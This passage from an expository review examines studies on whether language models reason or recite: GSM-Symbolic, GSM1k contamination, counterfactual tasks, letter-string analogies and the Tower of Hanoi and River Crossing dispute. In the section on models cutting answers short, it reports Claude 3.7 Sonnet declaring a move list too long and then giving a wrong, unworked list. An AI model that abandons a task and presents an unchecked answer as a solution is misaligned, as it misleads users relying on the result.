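Scores also varied between the 50 sets. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models try to reproduce solution steps from their training data rather than genuinely reasoning.

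Some questions also had one or two added conditions that affected the answer. With two extra conditions, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 44.8%, while o1-preview's stayed at about 94%. The extra conditions add steps to the problem rather than just changing its surface, so we would expect a drop from almost any solver that sometimes makes mistakes.

### How much a score varies by chance

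Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argue that there is nothing surprising about the spread between sets. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, and its results on different questions are independent. On a set of N questions, the standard deviation of the number it gets right is

√(N × p × (1 − p)) = √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4

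The model's score will fall between 72% and 88% about 19 times out of 20. If it takes 50 such tests, its best and worst scores will typically be about 18 points apart, even though its ability stays the same. Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini both averaged about 80%, and the gaps between their best and worst scores, 12 and 15 points, are if anything smaller than this calculation predicts.

The spreads are probably smaller because some questions are harder than others. A model that always solved the same 80 questions and always failed the other 20 would score exactly 80% every time. In reply to the criticism, Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a solver who really understood the questions should behave this way. Gemma2-9B sometimes solved a question but failed it when the names were changed. The researchers set most of the models to choose the most probable token every time, so random word choice can't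 explain this. The spread is therefore evidence that the models were inconsistent, but its size doesn't show why, since a person who occasionally misreads a question would be inconsistent too.

### Did new numbers lower the scores?

Chance also affects the score on the 100 original questions. A model whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score 85% on them and then appear to drop when the numbers change. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact and on that basis found significant differences for nearly all the models they checked. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for chance in both scores, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better.

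Two of those four results are doubtful. They are for the basic versions of Gemma-7B, one of the three models that did worse, and Llama 3 8B, the only one that did better. In the original table of scores, each has exactly the same average on the new questions as its instruction-tuned version, which looks like a copying error.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their analysis gave each template its own level of difficulty, so that 50 versions of one hard question didn't count as 50 independent failures. Eight models showed a significant drop, compared with about one expected by chance if there were no real drops. The other 12 results are weak evidence that those models were unaffected, because a test with only 100 original questions would often miss a real drop of five points.

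The new questions also contained larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. In one problem about a box of toys, the original total was 62, but the template allowed only totals from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the additions in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop across all 100 questions, although other templates may have changed the numbers less. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers were larger across the dataset. After they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

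Arithmetic errors probably don't fully explain why scores fall on the new versions of GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma2-9B wrote out, and 98.9% were right on GSM8K compared with 98.3% on the new versions. For a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but Gemma2-9B's score fell by 8. Długosz and colleagues also found that large numbers had no effect on this model. The drop disappeared when they reworded the solved examples in the prompt, which usually come from GSM8K itself. They suggest that Gemma2-9B had learned patterns from its training data that helped with the original questions in their usual format.

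The proposed explanations differ for other models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model could write a short program to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2B no longer showed a significant drop when the examples listed the known quantities before solving the problem, so its drop may have come from trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what. These explanations are guesses from patterns of scores, and all the models were small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters. But the explanations make it hard to defend a single conclusion about how language models reason.

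### A fresh copy of the benchmark

Changing the numbers in a GSM8K question is a limited check for contamination, because a model that has memorised the steps can reuse them. To rule this out, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the company Scale AI had people write 1,205 entirely new problems of the same kind. They initially kept this set, called GSM1k, private.

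The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. The problem writers matched the estimated number of steps, and the researchers discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data dates from before GSM8K's release, each did about equally well on the two sets.

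The models with the largest drop scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. With more than 1,200 questions in each set, the difference between two scores near 80% has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a gap of 2 points but is very unlikely to explain one of 8. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop.

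Models that gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some had partly memorised it, but the relationship was modest. One of the models with the largest gaps gave the text a fairly low probability, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training may have included information about the right reasoning steps without the questions. Developers can also choose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores, which would favour versions that happen to suit that test.

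Contaminated models could still solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, whether or not it has seen the test.

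### The irrelevant sentence

The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding an irrelevant detail to the question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Ivanova and colleagues found that this drop was statistically significant for every model. Llama 3 8B did no better when the prompt contained eight solved problems, each with an irrelevant sentence that the solution correctly left out, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

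The models may have taken the sentence as a hint. School problems seldom mention something for no reason, so a solver might assume that Oliver doesn't count the small kiwis. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a test of this idea on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant sentences, so the test used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. The drop was about as large as in the original study.

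GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added sentence was truly irrelevant and accepted only 117, including "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls". On the questions with accepted sentences, the three models scored at most 2 points lower than without the added sentence, a drop that could be due to chance. The result was similar when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and accepted about three times as many. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so newer models can't be the whole reason these results differ from the original ones.

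The method has a weakness, because the sentences that mislead models may also be the ones that a model judges to be ambiguous. GPT-5.5 rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", but a careful reader who wants today's price would ignore last month's. In the original study, o1-preview made this kind of mistake when asked what Liam should pay now for items with stated current prices. It took off 10% because prices had been 10% lower the year before. Giving the same questions to people would show which sentences are really ambiguous. Until someone does that, the 2026 result is good evidence that recent models ignore plainly irrelevant details, but it doesn't show that all the original errors were reasonable.

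### Changing the rules

The most extensive early test of changed rules is in *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023). They call such tests counterfactual tasks, because the model has to work under conditions that differ from the usual ones. One example is addition in base 9, where the digits go up to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 46 and 35, we add 6 and 5 to get eleven, write 2 and carry 1, which gives 82 instead of the 81 we would get in base 10.

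A model might fail simply because it didn't understand the new rule. To check for this, the researchers asked an easier question that also depended on the rule, such as which number comes after a given number in base 9. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, an earlier Google model, on 11 tasks. These are some of GPT-4's scores when it wrote out its reasoning:

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule, accuracy | Changed rule, accuracy | Easier question, changed rule |
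|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predict a program's output | Lists are numbered from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Give the coordinates of objects | Compass directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Judge whether chess moves are legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
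| Complete a group in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

The other tasks were writing programs, finding the subject and verb in reordered English, drawing objects upside down or sideways, playing chords on a retuned instrument, and recalling the notes of a tune in a new key.

Accuracy nearly always fell, but in most tasks it stayed above chance, so GPT-4 could apply some of what it had learned to the new rules. Chess is an exception, because half of the openings were legal and a score of 53.6% on 400 of them is consistent with guessing. Wu and colleagues say that a model can do some reasoning and some reciting. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones.

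The easier questions suggest that GPT-4 usually understood the instructions. If it had handled each column of a base-9 sum as reliably as it found the next number, it would have got about 81% of two-digit sums right, but it got 38.6%. Common variants were often easier than rare ones, as with the ciphers. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10.

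Wu and colleagues see further evidence of memorisation in longer sums. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. But if errors in different columns were independent, a solver that gets 38.6% of two-column sums right would get about 15% of four-column sums right, so the extra columns are enough to explain the steep fall in base 9.

With 16 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8, and the gap between base 10 and base 9 shrank from about 60 points to 12. Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained, but most of it closed without further training. As with the nested sentences, the examples may have taught GPT-4 a method instead of revealing one it already had.

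Changed rules can also make a task harder in itself. To play a tune in a new key, for example, musicians often recall it in its usual key and then shift the notes, which takes an extra step. Wu and colleagues didn't test people on their tasks, but they expect that people could adapt given enough time. That is plausible for base 9, though many people would also make mistakes on a first attempt.

More recent work tests whether models can follow a written rule when it conflicts with what they have learned. CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”* (2026) describes an experiment by Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues on computer programs. They swapped the meanings of "+" and "−" in some programs, and in others replaced the signs with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen. If the old meanings interfere,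 models should do worse with the swapped signs than with the new characters. A model that can't follow written rules at all should fail with both.

Each of the 11 models had to predict a program's final result, identify the rules that applied and trace each step. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did well on all three tasks, and it failed when the programs had nested loops and other complex structures. Complex programs are harder under ordinary rules too, so that failure alone doesn't show that the new rules were the problem. The other ten models' weaker results do suggest that few of the models tested could reliably follow unfamiliar rules.

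### The dispute over letter-string analogies

Counterfactual tasks led to a longer argument about analogies. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m".

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on several kinds of analogy, including letter strings and a number puzzle modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test. They gave GPT-3 no solved examples, and concluded that a general ability to reason by analogy had emerged from its training.

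Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar problems in its training data. They wrote new problems with a shuffled alphabet, and in some of them the solver had to move two places along it instead of one. GPT-3 did much worse on the new problems. Hodel and West also tested people, to confirm that the problems were reasonable rather than to compare people with GPT-3.

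Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then compared people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' accuracy fell sharply when the alphabet changed, while people's stayed about the same, as Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) recount in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was less general than people's. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they also used alphabets made of symbols and included comprehension checks like those of Wu and colleagues.

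Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to both critiques in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They pointed out that they had invented some of the original tests, including the number puzzle, which already put the digits in unusual orders. In another, the model had to change "cold, cool, warm" in the same way that "p q r" changes to "p q s". GPT-3 is unlikely to have seen these problems.

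Their main argument was that the altered problems also test counting. The shuffled alphabet began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l b", the solver has to find k and b in the list and notice that b comes two places after k. The same change turns "t n j r" into "t n j a". Counting would be an auxiliary demand, in the terms used earlier, because a model could understand the analogy but lose its place in the list.

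Webb and colleagues gave the problems to about 100 people for each step size, and each person solved six. People got only 51.5% right with steps of two, significantly worse than with steps of one. GPT-4 did worse than people overall. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, and it mostly used the code to find the positions of letters, without being told to. GPT-4 followed a simpler rule that fitted the example in 46% of its errors, as people did in 39% of theirs in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

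This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve the altered analogies with help, but it doesn't show that counting specifically was the obstacle. Ordinary GPT-4 was instructed to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote a long chain of thought, which might have helped even without the code. A fair test would let both versions reason at length and give only one of them code. The version with code was also tested on just 60 problems of each step size, so its score could be several points too high or too low by chance.

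The critics showed that GPT-3 and GPT-4, when prompted in the ordinary way, relied much more on the familiar alphabet than people did. Webb and colleagues showed that this doesn't prove that GPT-4 couldn't reason by analogy. The results with people also conflict less than they seem to. Lewis and Mitchell found that people coped well with changed alphabets, while Webb and colleagues found that people struggled when the problems also used steps of two. A model that fails those problems may be failing at something many people also find hard.

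Newer models have largely overtaken the dispute about whether a language model can solve such problems. Long and colleagues gave five models 1,200 problems each, using the same kinds of analogy and a single shuffled alphabet:

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
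| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the earlier human average of 51.5% on problems with steps of two. GPT-5.4 did so apparently without running code, so whatever made GPT-4 fail is not a limit on language models in general. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 still solved 89.3% of the problems with steps of one.

On steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the problems that asked it to replace a letter that was out of order, but an average of about 75% of the other five kinds. It could have consistently interpreted the replacement problems in another way, since the test accepted only one answer to each. Long and colleagues didn't determine the cause.

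Newer models may also have scored high because they trained on these problems, which Webb and colleagues had made public along with their code in 2024. A shuffled alphabet is no longer unfamiliar once it appears in the training data. Retesting the models with a newly shuffled alphabet would be an easy way to check.

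## Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing: a dispute over what failure shows

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models' accuracy on four puzzles dropped to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Critics objected that having to write long answers could make a model fail a puzzle it could otherwise solve, much as losing count in a shuffled alphabet can make it fail an analogy. The researchers worked at Apple, and several had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*. Their paper came out in June and drew rebuttals within days. In November they released a revised version with replies to the critics.

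### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues wanted tests whose difficulty they could control and whose answers models were unlikely to have seen. They had noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American maths contest than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on it. One possible reason was contamination. They turned to these puzzles instead:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
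|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too | 11 for three pairs and a boat for two |
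| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Rises roughly in line with n |

A simple procedure solves Tower of Hanoi. To move five disks, you move the top four to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, then move the four on top of it. The same procedure moves the four, and so on down to a single disk. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

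The tests mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator then replayed the moves. Any illegal move made an answer wrong, but a solution with more moves than necessary still counted as correct.

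On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at middle sizes, but at large sizes all the models scored zero or close to it. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Claude with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves, yet it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

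Two other results surprised the researchers more. Models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but the chains became shorter near the size where accuracy reached zero, even though most were well below the token limit. Models also still failed at about the same sizes when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that reasoning models fail to develop "generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". They suggest that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

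### Whether the answer fits

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the tests were at fault, not the models. (The language model Claude Opus did most of the writing.) One objection was that the answers were too long for the token limit.

The first version of the comment assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves after each move. At 10 tokens per move, a puzzle with M moves would then take about 5M² tokens, and a model limited to 64,000 tokens would run out of room between six and seven disks. That is close to where the models began to fail, so it looked like a complete explanation. But other readers pointed out that models go straight to the final list when the puzzle is large.

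The second version counts each move once, so eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, 12 about 41,000 and 13 about 82,000. The token limit makes puzzles with 13 or more disks impossible but can't explain failures at eight, and Lawsen now accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. The revised Apple paper leaves out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

### Models that cut the answer short

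Lawsen's fallback argument is that models choose to stop, and there is direct evidence that some do. In a June 2025 rerun of the Tower of Hanoi test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full list of moves for nine or more disks would take too many tokens. It gave the correct algorithm, then produced a wrong list of moves without working through them. Skipping the working would explain why chains of thought get shorter on the largest puzzles.

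Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes long before the model reaches its token limit, around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. This is a good answer to the claim about the token limit but a poor one to the claim that models stopped working carefully, because a carelessly written list would also go wrong early. Carelessness might even explain why Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, a result the researchers found puzzling.

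Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tried to measure how often models give up. They gave six reasoning models puzzles with 2 to 12 disks and used other language models to search the chains of thought for remarks that the answer would be too long to write out. They call such worry "context anxiety" and attribute a failure to it when a model abandons the task while making a remark of this kind:

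| Model | Accuracy, 8 disks | Accuracy, 10 disks | Failures attributed to giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41% | 8% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 5% | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34% | 7% | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 22% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 16% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 3% | 5.1% |

These figures are rough. When people checked 50 of the chains of thought, the automatic method had found worry in 21.2% of those where they saw none, so the lowest percentages in the last column could consist mostly of false alarms. Some of the accuracies can't be exact either. The study reports 98% in one setting, but with 30 problems, 29 right answers would give 97% and 30 would give 100%. The study also estimates that Claude models use 25 tokens per move, which means a 12-disk solution takes about 102,000 tokens. Those models could write only 64,000, so Claude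 was right that the answer wouldn't fit at that size.

Even so, the table suggests that giving up does not explain most failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash seldom gave up but had the lowest accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up most often and was more accurate.

The researchers also tried to reduce such remarks by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on successful chains of thought that contained none. They trained it only on puzzles with an even number of disks and tested it on odd numbers. At seven disks, the rate of detected worry fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one extra problem out of 30. At five disks, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. Igbinedion and colleagues take their results as evidence that models often abandon puzzles they could solve. But at seven disks, this model still failed nearly every puzzle when it gave up less often, which suggests that it could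 not have solved most of them anyway.

### Steady errors and a sudden collapse

As in long multiplication, a small, constant chance of error per move could also explain the steep fall in Tower of Hanoi, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In the Apple study by Shojaee and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. A constant error rate per move would predict about 3% at nine. Igbinedion and colleagues report that o4-mini solved 83% of the seven-disk puzzles. A constant error rate would then predict 69% at eight disks and 22% at ten, and the reported scores are 61% and 22%.

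*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a cleaner test of this explanation. The puzzle always had ten disks, but the model was asked for only a set number of opening moves, so the length of the answer could vary while the puzzle stayed the same. The disk labels were shuffled to prevent models from using a memorised solution. Accuracy again collapsed on longer answers, and the results fitted the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. The paper concludes that the collapse isn't a failure of reasoning. The fit alone can't establish this, because a model that sometimes loses track of the procedure would also make occasional errors. But it does mean that the sudden drop needs no separate explanation.

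In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues answer a narrower version of this objection. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and a long answer gives an unlucky choice more chances to spoil it. The researchers therefore made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, and it still failed on puzzles with eight or more disks. This shows that random choice isn't the main source of the errors, but errors could still accumulate, since a model can make mistakes without randomness. The test is also weak evidence of how suddenly accuracy falls. Without randomness, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and there is only one standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle of each size, so the score at each size has to be close to 0% or 100%.

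### River Crossing puzzles without a solution

The original Apple study used a three-person boat in all the larger River Crossing puzzles, including those with six or more pairs. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzles with six or more pairs can't be solved. A solution exists only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the boat's capacity, so a three-person boat can take five pairs across but not six. The study scored every model as failing these impossible puzzles, including any model that correctly recognised they were impossible.

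Blocks World had a less serious flaw. Lawsen quotes a prompt for the "minimum sequence of moves", although the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding one that works, so models may have attempted a harder problem than the one the researchers scored. The prompt in the revised paper no longer contains the word "minimum".

The revised paper also drops the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this hardly matters, because most of the models were already failing at three pairs. This is their strongest point, because an 11-move answer is far below the token limit, is unlikely to prompt complaints about length, and leaves little room for rare errors to build up. The first illegal move typically came around move four.

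They also print a chain of thought in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails with only two pairs. It rejects three legal positions because it misjudges who is on which bank, then accepts a solution that leaves an actor with the wrong agent. The prompt already contained a correct solution to the two-pair puzzle as a formatting example. One transcript doesn't show how often this happens, but an error like this has nothing to do with length.

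Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*) tested another reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each of a range of solvable River Crossing puzzles. It had little trouble with those that used a two-person boat, which are solvable only with three pairs or fewer. Failure at three pairs was therefore a weakness of only some reasoning models.

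Gemini also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This puzzle is much easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so no position is illegal, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. Gemini's success shows that it could write nearly 200 correct moves when they follow a simple repeating pattern, but it is weak evidence about Gemini's ability to plan.

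The hardest puzzles had four or, especially, five pairs and a boat for three. Gemini used the most tokens and succeeded least often on these. They involve fewer people than the 100-pair puzzle but lack its easy pattern. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a graph of accuracy against size shows how accuracy changes with difficulty only if the boat's capacity stays the same and the puzzles remain solvable.

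Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models do badly on River Crossing because larger examples are rare on the web. That can't be the whole explanation for failures at three pairs, since the solution for three pairs and a two-person boat is easy to find online, usually in a version about jealous husbands or missionaries and cannibals. In the June rerun, models seemed to do much better when the prompt used one of these familiar versions instead of actors and agents. They sometimes gave the right answer even when their chain of thought had failed to find it. This was an informal observation, but it looks like the data dependence found with ciphers, and so Gemini's success at three pairs could partly be recall.

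### Knowing the algorithm and carrying it out

Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 to write a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The solution has 32,767 moves, but the program is only a few lines long. The models nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen says there were too few trials for a proper statistical test and gives no exact scores.

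Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't require a model to work anything out. They compare it to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher cares about the student's understanding rather than the answer. The first part of this reply is right, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could produce the program from memory. But the program is still good evidence that these models had the recipe available, so they don't fail to write out the moves because they don't know the recipe.

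This makes it less surprising that models did no better when the prompt included the algorithm. If a model already knows the algorithm, supplying it adds nothing, and the difficulty lies in applying it hundreds of times without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues had expected an improvement because they thought following an algorithm would take much less work than finding one.

The revised paper answers this objection with a second puzzle, Checker Jumping. It is less well known, so a model is less likely to have memorised its solution, yet supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But unlike the recipe for Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm in that prompt tells the model to try every possible move and back up whenever it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to search through wrong turns, which is most of the work the algorithm was supposed to save. So the failure on Checker Jumping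 doesn't show that models can't follow a recipe.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, ran the fairer version, with the best strategy for each puzzle in the prompt. Models still became unreliable as the puzzles grew, which supports the Apple team's view that carrying out steps is a problem in itself. (Abbé's affiliations include Apple.)

### A few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. Each request started from the position the model had reached. They tried three to ten disks, with ten attempts at each size, and Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. They conclude that output limits can't be the only cause and that the models also have trouble with the puzzle itself.

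The experiment rules out the token limit as the cause of the failure, and makes it much less likely that Gemini gave up because the solution was too long. But errors could still have accumulated, because Gemini had to make all 255 moves correctly to solve eight disks, however many answers it split them across. Starting in the middle can also be harder than starting at the beginning, because the model has to work out from the positions of the disks which step of the procedure comes next.

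Pushkin and Abbé reduced that difficulty by putting the strategy in every request and asking for one move at a time. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini then had an error rate of at most 8% on any single move. That rate would ruin a long solution, but asking for each move several times and taking a majority vote can correct most of the mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues with using this method to make a major advance on Tower of Hanoi.

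Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of Gemini take turns moving the disks. This went worse, and trouble began at only four disks. In most attempts the copies made no illegal moves but shifted disks back and forth without reaching the goal. Such a loop looks more like a failure of planning than a slip in carrying out a plan. But the copies also had to work out the position from each other's moves, which a single model doesn't have to do. This auxiliary demand may explain some of the trouble.

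### Execution, planning and reasoning in general

The dispute mixes up three claims. The most modest is that these models make mistakes when they carry out a long procedure by hand. Strong evidence for this comes from the critics' experiments as well as Apple's. The mistakes occur even when the answer fits within the token limit, when the prompt contains the strategy and when the model writes a few moves at a time. Lawsen treats writing out the moves as mere typing, which seems too dismissive. Someone who wants a model to apply the same rule to 1,000 records needs it to do so accurately, at least when it can't run a program.

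The claim that models can't plan is much stronger, and Tower of Hanoi is a bad test of it because a solver who knows the recipe never needs to choose between plans. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) distinguishes planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). It argues that the Apple paper mistook failures of execution for limits in reasoning or planning, which is probably right for Tower of Hanoi.

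River Crossing is a better test of planning, because a solver has to look ahead to avoid illegal positions. The failures at three pairs are good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other models that failed were bad at this kind of search, or at keeping track of the rules while they searched. They don't show that all reasoning models lack this ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the three-pair puzzle, possibly with help from memory, but had trouble with the tightest puzzles, so it can plan, but only to a limited extent.

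The results on the four puzzles don't come close to establishing the broadest claim, that these models can't reason in a general way. Shojaee and colleagues describe the puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning tasks, and their paper has no human comparison. Many people who understand Tower of Hanoi would make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks, and few would conclude that those people can't reason. A model's failure at ten disks does refute the claim that it applies the recipe correctly at any size. A conclusion about reasoning in general would require evidence that the same weakness limits the model on other problems, including ones that don't require hundreds of exact steps.

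### Results from 2026

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six newer models on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. All six solved the two easiest levels of Tower of Hanoi, but at the fourth level every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed completely. In River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable throughout, while the others often failed from the second level on. GPT-5 Pro also lasted longest in Checker Jumping. It did best overall, with about 80% of its answers correct across all the puzzles, despite its failure in Tower of Hanoi.

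The results are hard to compare with Apple's because Utsho and colleagues report them by level rather than by number of disks. They also count an answer as a "collapse" if it is incomplete or the scoring program can't read it. That category could include refusals, answers that ran out of tokens and answers in the wrong format, which are the causes debated in the earlier dispute.

Utsho and colleagues also repeat the doubtful inference that accuracy should fall gradually if a model follows an algorithm and abruptly if it relies on pattern matching. But as they point out themselves, accumulating errors also make success in Tower of Hanoi fall sharply as disks are added.

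Pushkin and Abbé's work on Checker Jumping is more informative about why newer models fail. They gave o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two open models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models almost never got most moves wrong, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time with 12 or more checkers of each colour, as did GPT-5.2 with 15. Accumulating random errors can't explain this pattern, and a majority vote doesn't help on a move that the model usually gets wrong.

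To fix this, they had the model look ahead. An ordinary program prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they don't, the program has the model write out eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and takes a vote on the disputed move. A wrong move often leads to trouble within a few moves, so writing those moves out gives the model a chance to notice and correct the mistake. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of the puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves, and o4-mini solved 76% of those with 13, which take 195. Asking for one move at a time with a vote had stopped working for o4-mini beyond 11 checkers of each colour.

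GPT-5.2 and o4-mini ran at their low reasoning setting, and companies have since released stronger models, so these sizes are not the limit for current systems. The difficult moves also differed from model to model. If Checker Jumping had steps beyond language models in general, the models should have failed on the same ones.

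## One rule at many sizes, and whether one test predicts another

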